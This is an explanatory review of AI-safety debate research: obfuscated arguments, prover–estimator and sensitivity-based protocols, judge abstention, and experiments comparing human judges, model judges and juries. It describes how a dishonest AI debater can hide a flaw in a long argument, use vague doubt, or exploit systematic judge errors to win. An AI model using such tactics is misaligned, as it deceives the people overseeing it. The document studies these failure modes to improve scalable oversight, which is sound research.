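An honest argument with a correct conclusion can put the judge in almost the same position if it has so many steps that a few errors would ruin it, and a dishonest critic insists that it contains them. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says that errors are unlikely enough to trust it, and another who disagrees. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

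Suppose a 200-step argument is either sound or has one false step, and the judge checks ten steps at random. If there is a false step, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge began by thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no error in those ten steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 48.7%. The judge would have to check 180 steps to have a 90% chance of finding a flaw.

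A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will end up. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that neither side can settle and that both consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false, while claim 2 counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can split both claims in a similar way. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, of which exactly one is false, so each has a 99.6% chance of being true.

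In ordinary language, the debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in such an argument except to read every step.

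Their honest arguments were also long, and two already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 96% a step, it falls to 29%. A judge therefore has to tell 99% from 96% on single steps to know whether the whole argument is probably sound. Barnes and Christiano thought it unreasonable to expect such confidence of a judge, and the model judges described earlier were overconfident by far more than three percentage points.

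### The factoring example

The two cases look most alike in a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly shows that it does, and then proves the test reliable in two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

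At least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the secret factors. A debater who could always identify the false claim could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds an error in the proof, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor of a 617-digit number is hardly evidence. The judge could also check the whole proof, since one such test relies only on Fermat's little theorem, which can be proved in about a page.

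They expect other cases to be less clear, because the honest and dishonest arguments may be of the same kind. Mathematicians have believed some faulty proofs for years. An expert may also find an argument suspicious without being able to justify this to the judge. In a comment, Barnes gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy.

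Barnes and Christiano conclude that, despite the theorems about PSPACE and NEXP, a debate can establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power.

### Who carries the burden of proof

The judge still needs a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. If the judge accepts them, a defender with a wrong answer can win by obfuscation. If the judge rejects them, a critic can defeat any long argument by saying that it probably contains an error somewhere. Such an objection takes even less effort than the quibbles described earlier, because those pointed to a particular line.

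Accepting half of these arguments as a compromise would not help. A judge who can't tell right arguments from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate under any rule, so J is 0 for these arguments and the defender gains nothing by being right. The choice of rule only changes the mix of false endorsements and false rejections.

One option is to make the defender write down the whole argument and then check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the opponent uses exponentially many. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge, which for a large program would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

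### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the critic express doubt without having to locate the flaw. The defender becomes a prover, Alice, who breaks her claim into smaller ones. The critic becomes an estimator, Bob, who says how likely each of them is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that her answer is right. She earns a small reward that rises with this probability.
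2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's estimate for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
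5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. In the last round, the judge rules directly on a claim small enough to check, and the players compare Bob's probability with the ruling.

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and she supports it with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, but neither player knows which. Bob says that her answer is certainly wrong, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is 0. This matches his claim that her answer is certainly wrong, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

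Suppose she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge then rules on it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, the same move gains her 0.1 every time. Bob therefore loses by expressing vague doubt when Alice knows that her steps are right, but not when she is bluffing. This is how the protocol avoids the dilemma about the burden of proof.

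But the 0.1 must be large enough to matter. With 1,000 subclaims, Bob could give each a 99.9% chance of being true and lose only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, however the errors coincide.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the claim holds unless at least a sixth of all the studies are wrong. The most efficient way to overturn it is to reverse a random quarter of the favourable studies. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 30 steps that must all be right, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 30. If each step has a 1% chance of being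 wrong and the errors never coincide, the chain fails 30% of the time.

Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that a truthful Alice who catches Bob late still gains more than she lost earlier.

### What the theorem guarantees

If d is the number of levels through which Alice breaks down her claim, the main theorem has two parts:

- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question in it correctly, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
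- **A dishonest prover gains little.** For every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob, needing not much more computation than hers, that limits her average reward to her share of right answers divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error.

The limit on a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. But if Alice is right and has only fragile arguments, Bob can defeat those too. The protocol therefore avoids endorsing wrong answers but can reject correct ones, and Alice has to find at least one stable argument for each answer.

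This excludes a lot of mathematics, where every step of a proof usually has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and using the protocol only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the formal work but said it does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. She conceded that the honest debaters in those trials may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

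Independence is hard to establish. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but asked whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence were independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, discusses the same weakness. If ten studies used the same contaminated sample, a majority vote among them would be no more reliable than one study.

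The revised paper of July 2026 defines stability differently. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities and led to an error in the main theorem that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. The new definition covers errors that occur together, but it doesn't make them less likely.

The guarantee about dishonest provers also has practical limits. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For nine subclaims this factor is about 134 million, so the theory allows only a few subclaims at a time, while an argument from many studies would naturally have dozens.

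Bob also needs roughly the same knowledge as Alice. Irving said in the comments that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

### Random checks with a guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a newer protocol that does not need most of Bob's estimates. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judge rules on the last subclaim.

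Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, and checking one of the 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 of 99, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the result, and a random check may find it only 2% of the time. Bob can object to a claim of only 50, in which case Alice loses.

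Bob doesn't have to know which paper is wrong. With three levels, each with a ρ of 4, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer, and 191 debates have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does.

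Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only source of information is human judgements that it can't look inside. With m judgements, the chance of telling a true conclusion from a false one improves by at most m/ρᵈ. For ten checks of an argument with 200 steps that must all be right, the limit is 10/200, the same 5% as before.

The proof treats the judge's rulings as correct by definition. If a judge instead gets 2% of the final subclaims wrong, an honest Alice has a 98% chance of losing at least once in 191 debates, so a single loss would not prove that her answer is false. An experimenter would have to look at how often she loses, which is 2% of debates if she is honest and about 3.5% if she is lying and Bob catches her only as often as the theorem requires. The gap is J/ρᵈ, so even a small error rate in the judge matters when the debate has several levels.

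### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long stories. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The estimator learned from the Brier score on each subclaim, and reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge.

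| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| Well-calibrated estimates | Brier scores fluctuated without steady improvement, and accuracy stayed around 60% |
| Stable arguments | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they should have supported |
| Near-optimal play by both sides | The prover hardly changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
| Reliable final rulings | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

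Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the story.

Guan and Hou say the failure was structural, not merely a matter of scale. They are right that a theorem about best strategies doesn't show that training will find them. But their experiment can't separate this problem from the weakness of the models. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so even the smallest model, with runs of up to 100 iterations, received at most about 20 updates. The measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. A prover that has learned almost nothing can't show what a trained one would do, and models that can't write relevant subclaims never reach the situation the theorem describes.

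The test also barely covered obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation, and they included no arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw. They acknowledge these limits and say the results do not refute prover–estimator debate. The results do show that its rewards are not enough to teach small models the game from scratch. Guan and Hou sensibly recommend making the final rulings reliable first, then training the estimator separately, and then training the two sides together.

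### Measuring a judge on questions nobody can check

Tests of obfuscation need an experimenter who knows something that the judge and both debaters do not. In one design, the experimenter could take a sound argument of 200 steps and make a second version with one false step. The same judge would read both versions, each time with a critic who says there is a flaw but can't say where. The two acceptance rates would give the judge's J for arguments of this kind. The false step would have to be hard for the critic to find, because otherwise the test would only measure how the judge handles ordinary criticism.

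Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges and a reliability target as demanding as the one set in 2019.

When no program can mark the answers, experimenters can use expert verdicts as the standard. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, describes GPQA, a set of such questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Other experts in the same subfield could answer them, but experts from other fields did poorly even after half an hour or more with a search engine. A judge from outside the field therefore needs the debaters' help.

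Experts also make mistakes, and like the faulty labels described earlier, their mistakes can make a good judge look worse than it is. But a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the expert looks better than it is.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weak model judges on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. They focused on cases where two stronger models gave different answers and at least one was right. When both models had to keep defending their answers, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen between the two at random. When the models could concede or narrow their disagreement to one point, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

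This is a useful gain, but it is weak evidence about the judges. If the two models agree, the judge will usually accept their answer, so the result depends mostly on whether the models converge on the right one. They can agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The method assumes that both models are honest. To measure the judge, an experimenter would have to separately score the cases where the models still disagree.

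A judge that is reliable on questions with known answers may not be reliable on other questions. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes checking this by training a judge on several tasks with known answers, freezing it, and testing it on a new kind of task whose answers only the experimenters know. The same team had trained a judge on debates about hidden stories, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%. All of these questions came from one dataset, so the result doesn't show that the judge's skill transfers to other subjects.

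### Leaving a question unresolved

A judge who can't decide whether a long argument is sound could also decline to rule. In the Anthropic and New York University plan, the judge should confidently favour an answer only after seeing a complete case for it. If one debater argued better but left important questions open, the judge should stay at 50–50. The researchers hope this will reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, because the judge no longer has to choose a winner when neither case is clear.

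Evaluating judges who can abstain requires both the share of questions they resolve and their error rate on those questions. In the human debates about stories described earlier, judges were right 84% of the time, and the speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer in 6 or 7% of cases. If judges left open the questions they were less confident about, errors per 1,000 questions would fall from 160 to about 65. The error rate among resolved questions would be 8% if judges still resolved 800 of them, but 13% if they resolved only 500, which is not much better than the original 16%.

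Even the best abstaining judge cannot settle some questions. The speaker said the approach doesn't work if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

When verdicts serve as rewards, letting the judge abstain also brings back the dilemma about the burden of proof, because an unresolved debate still needs a reward. If both sides get half a point, a defender with a wrong answer can obfuscate and get 0.5 instead of 0, and a critic facing a right answer can get 0.5 by being vague. If the defender gets nothing, the critic gains even more from being vague. This may partly explain why allowing draws did not help in the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind.

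A judge may also learn from well-behaved debaters when to abstain, then meet others who behave badly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a discussion between a prover and a verifier to decide which answers to trust. It assumes the prover defends the answer it considers best, and warns that a strategic prover could defeat the resulting signal or even reverse it.

### Judges who take sides anyway

Some questions should stay unresolved because people reasonably disagree about them. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) draws such questions from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. It places five models in different roles, with the same questions and a neutral option in each.

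Models were usually most neutral when they answered directly. On matters of taste, their share of neutral verdicts was 72 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two written answers instead, and 22 to 58 points lower when they judged a debate. On ambiguous language, though, models were often more neutral when they scored each answer separately, and Llama 3.1 8B called more ties after debates.

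The share of debates called a tie depended mainly on which model was judging. Averaged over all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8 to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%, whichever models were arguing.

These figures probably overstate how readily the models took a view on the questions themselves. The models were told to compare answers on helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could prefer the better-written answer without agreeing with it. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with one-word answers in a test with GPT-4o, the judge became extremely neutral, which suggests it was responding to the arguments more than to the positions. All five models are also old now.

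But any plan that relies on judges abstaining has a problem if they assume that the better argument settles the question. Giving these judges a neutral option did not ensure that they used it. A test of abstention should therefore include questions with no right answer, or debates that leave out the decisive evidence, and count how often the judge still picks a winner.

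## Human judges, model judges and panels

Two model judges can read the same debates and disagree about how many have a winner, so they may also differ in how often they pick the right one. A judge's prior beliefs could matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tests both possibilities by giving people and eight models the same kind of debate and arranging for many of the judges to start with a mistaken belief.

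### Judges who start out wrong

The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific ones. The false general statement about aircraft is that nobody has built one that can reliably fly faster than sound. In one of the specific pairs, the US government in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Anyone who accepts the false general statement will probably choose the statement about research.

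Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each side had to stay consistent with its general statement. In the aircraft debate, one debater cited Concorde, and the other argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

Human judges first chose a general statement, which sorted them into "grounded" judges (right) and "erroneous" judges (wrong). They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The five human experiments produced 507 decisions, one per person. Three of them involved no discussion among judges:

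| What the judge saw | Judges | All judges | Grounded | Erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% |

Only the overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer in that experiment, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched away from it. In consultancy, judges changed their minds about equally often in both directions.

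Still, 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements, and with 92 judges it is hard to distinguish from guessing. It is 8.9 points higher than the final score after consultancy, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The evidence that debate moved judges in the right direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them more reliable than consultancy did.

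The last row is a test of whether a correction carries over to another claim on the same topic. Carro and colleagues think it does, because accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of question. But the difference could plausibly be anything from −15 to +13 points, and an accuracy of 58.4% is not significantly better than chance.

### The same test with models

The five proprietary models could already answer most of the questions correctly. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates at which judges changed their answers.

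| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change is significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, but this could be chance (p = 0.068).

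Much of the contrast with people comes from the different starting points. If a share p of a judge's first answers is right, and debate corrects a share c of the wrong ones and loses a share a of the right ones, accuracy changes by

c(1 − p) − ap.

At the rates measured in people, debate raises accuracy when the starting accuracy p is below 77% and lowers it when p is above 77%. A model that started at 85% and responded to debate exactly as people did would have fallen to about 81%, so debate would have appeared to harm it.

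By these rates, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models responded to debate better than people did, because they corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and abandoned fewer right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers about as often as people did but corrected only half as many wrong ones. The title's contrast between people and models therefore fits Claude better than the other proprietary judges. The correction rates are rough, though, since each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct. The questions a well-informed model gets wrong may also be unusually hard, or the answer key may be wrong, since no subject expert checked the statements.

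Three small open models judged less accurately after a debate. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 68.2% to 58.6%, though only Gemma's drop is significant. The order of the speeches explains much of the decline. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These judges favoured whichever side they read first, whereas the judge in the group's earlier debates on moral dilemmas mostly favoured the second speaker.

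### Telling a model what to believe

Carro and colleagues wrote either the true or the false general statement into the judge's instructions to give the models a starting point more like people's. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains. The other three proprietary models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

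The judges given the false statement differed more:

| Judge with a false general belief | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 had made good use of debates when it wasn't told what to believe, so role-play probably explains its fall here. The researchers told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory. A person who has never heard of Concorde can learn about it from the debate, whereas GPT-5.2 presumably knew about Concorde and was pretending not to. This part of the experiment may measure how firmly a model stays in character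 as much as how it responds to evidence.

### Beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 who accepted the mainstream view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o had reference sources to cite in its arguments, and the judges could ask questions after each round.

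| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The abstract describes the improvement as greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2%. That figure is the gap between their final scores under debate (71.1%) and consultancy (55.9%), not their gain from debate. The same gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, is not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points, but the effect of consultancy varied with prior belief, lowering mainstream judges' scores and slightly raising sceptics'.

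Consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge gave it up 51% of the time if it was correct and 75% of the time if it was wrong. By these figures, judges gave way in most cases, though Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. Mainstream judges gave up 61% of the correct answers that a consultant argued against, and sceptics gave up 39%.

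An earlier version of the paper covered only COVID-19 and reported a 10% advantage for debate over consultancy. The latest version, from NeurIPS 2025, adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4–10% across the two subjects. This range is a better guide than the earlier figure to how debate might perform elsewhere.

### Where the two studies disagree

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16.3 points on the technical questions and 6.9 on COVID-19, but differences in starting accuracy can account for this gap. On the technical questions, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones. At those rates, the COVID-19 judges, who began at 63.2%, would have finished at 69.5%. They finished at 70.1%, though the close match may be partly luck.

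The studies' findings on prior beliefs also differ, but they conflict less than they seem to because the beliefs in one study bore more directly on the answers. On the technical questions, judges with a false general belief gained 24 points and the others 9, while sceptics and mainstream judges gained equally on COVID-19. The false statement about aircraft points directly to the wrong answer about US policy, so judges with false beliefs began at 20% and grounded judges at 62%. Scepticism about COVID-19 hardly predicted whether someone would be wrong about a particular claim, since the two groups began only about two points apart.

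Even on the technical questions, false beliefs did not make people noticeably harder to correct. Debate corrected 6 of the 18 grounded judges who started with the wrong specific answer and 13 of the 36 erroneous judges who did, or about a third of each group. The erroneous group gained more because twice as many of its judges started with the wrong answer.

Results still conflict on how accurately models judge when they imitate people. In the COVID-19 study, models given human-like personas, with demographic details and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. On the technical questions, the proprietary models given a general belief ended with 51% to 61% accuracy, close to people. The instructions for those questions were probably more forceful. The models' first specific answers matched the assigned belief 87% of the time,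 while people's matched their actual beliefs 67% of the time. A persona that includes scepticism about COVID-19 may let the model use more of its knowledge.

That doesn't explain why giving a judge a persona should make it almost nine points more accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested another kind of persona, such as "strict" and "lenient", on small models that marked exam-style answers and were given the reference answer. When the judges had to reply in a single word, the personas changed the strongest judges' scores by about half a point at most, but "lenient" lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by ten points. Personas can change verdicts, but these results give no general reason to expect an improvement.

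Nor does 78.5% show that models weigh arguments better than people. They may simply have known more about COVID-19 research before the debate began.

### The case for a jury

Asking the same judge again does not remove its systematic errors, and a debater can learn to exploit them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a low error rate on ordinary questions offers little protection against this. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally face, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards those questions.

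The post proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions. The defender can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they fall. As in cross-examination, a frozen copy of the critic is reset after every question. This copy decides when to overrule the judge, which stops the critic from overruling whatever is inconvenient.

A commenter asked how to set the permitted share when the right answers are unknown. One reply suggested estimating the error rate by having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another suggestion was to raise the share until debate stops making progress and then reduce it slightly, which bases the limit on what debate can tolerate rather than on how often the judge is wrong.

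According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. For example, a debater who relies on jargon would win all three votes if every juror is easily impressed by it, but only one if the second juror is instead impressed by length and the third by a confident tone.

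A majority vote also magnifies its members' shared tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, it is right 35% of the time.

### Judges who share their mistakes

Suppose K judges each have an error rate of ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Laddha and colleagues use a formula for the variance of the panel's error, meaning how much the share of judges who are wrong varies from question to question:

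ε(1 − ε) / K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The share of mistaken judges then stays close to ε, so the majority is rarely wrong when ε is below one half. If ρ is above 0, the variance never falls below ρε(1 − ε), however many judges there are. On some questions nearly all the judges are wrong together, so a majority vote can't correct the error. The expression in brackets is the same one used earlier to calculate that ten model judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

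The next table gives the majority's error rate when each judge is wrong 20% of the time. It assumes that all the judges give the same verdict on a share ρ of the questions and decide independently on the rest.

| Correlation of errors | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.56 | 20% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models from different companies. At that level of correlation, the majority would be wrong 11.2% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges.

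Laddha and colleagues found almost no benefit from juries of small models. They had each of 16 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, mark 64,824 answers to tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. They then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If its three members had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

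Some of these shared mistakes may be scoring errors. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible ending for a passage, six of the strongest judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they could reason at length, even though they had the reference answer. The six models could be making the same mistakes, but a faulty scoring program would also limit them all to about the same score. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their program may misclassify a small fraction of answers. Any such errors would make the judges look more alike than they are and hide some of the benefit of using a jury.

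### Votes among people and among copies of a model

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three human judges who had assessed the same debate separately. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain from before to after the debate was significant with both methods.

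Most of the improvement comes from the debate, but voting exaggerates it because a vote makes a mostly mistaken crowd worse and a mostly correct one better. After the debate, weighting the votes produced only two more correct groups than a simple majority (47 instead of 45), which could easily be chance. There is some reason to expect weighting to help with people, because they were right more often when they were more confident. In the pooled debate results, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

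Voting gave model panels no significant gain, whether they had three judges or seven. The judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers had told a narrow majority of each panel either the true general statement or the false one. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 95% of the time when most members had the true statement and 12% of the time when most had the false one. The vote therefore mainly reflected what the majority had been told, and adding more copies could not change that.

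The result fits the prediction that a panel keeps its members' errors when they share biases. The experiment did not test votes among different models, so it is not evidence against diverse juries.

These models' confidence was also a poor basis for weighting their judgments. It was about 10 points higher when an answer fitted the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was right.

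### When judges talk to each other

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. In the group experiment, 63.0% of people were right after reading a debate and 62.2% were right after discussing it for a few minutes, though their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. Among people who discussed the debate with two models assigned to opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

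In panels of seven model judges drawn from five models, with varied demographic personas, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Carro and colleagues found that requiring three Claude copies to agree lowered the share of correct panel verdicts from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, they counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 panels failed to agree and only 24 went from right to wrong, so many of the losses may have been deadlocks rather than agreements on a false answer. Discussion did not help in Laddha and colleagues' study either, where three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised and revised each other's verdicts were right 87.0% of the time,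 compared with 87.8% for one copy.

Judges in the minority often gave in. In three-judge Claude panels that didn't have to agree, minority judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time and majority judges 8.2%. Correct minorities also gave way more often than mistaken ones:

| Panel | Correct minority gives way | Mistaken minority gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
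| Seven Claude copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-judge Claude panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, despite reporting slightly higher confidence. The difference is not statistically significant. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, and that reversal is significant with seven judges but not with three.

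Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect views were more persuasive, or that judges who had been told something false held to it more firmly. Selection may also have contributed, because a judge who is still wrong after reading a debate has already resisted the case for the truth once and may be harder to move than a judge who was right all along. Whatever the cause, a correct juror in a panel of copies is less likely to end up voting for the wrong answer if it votes before the discussion starts.
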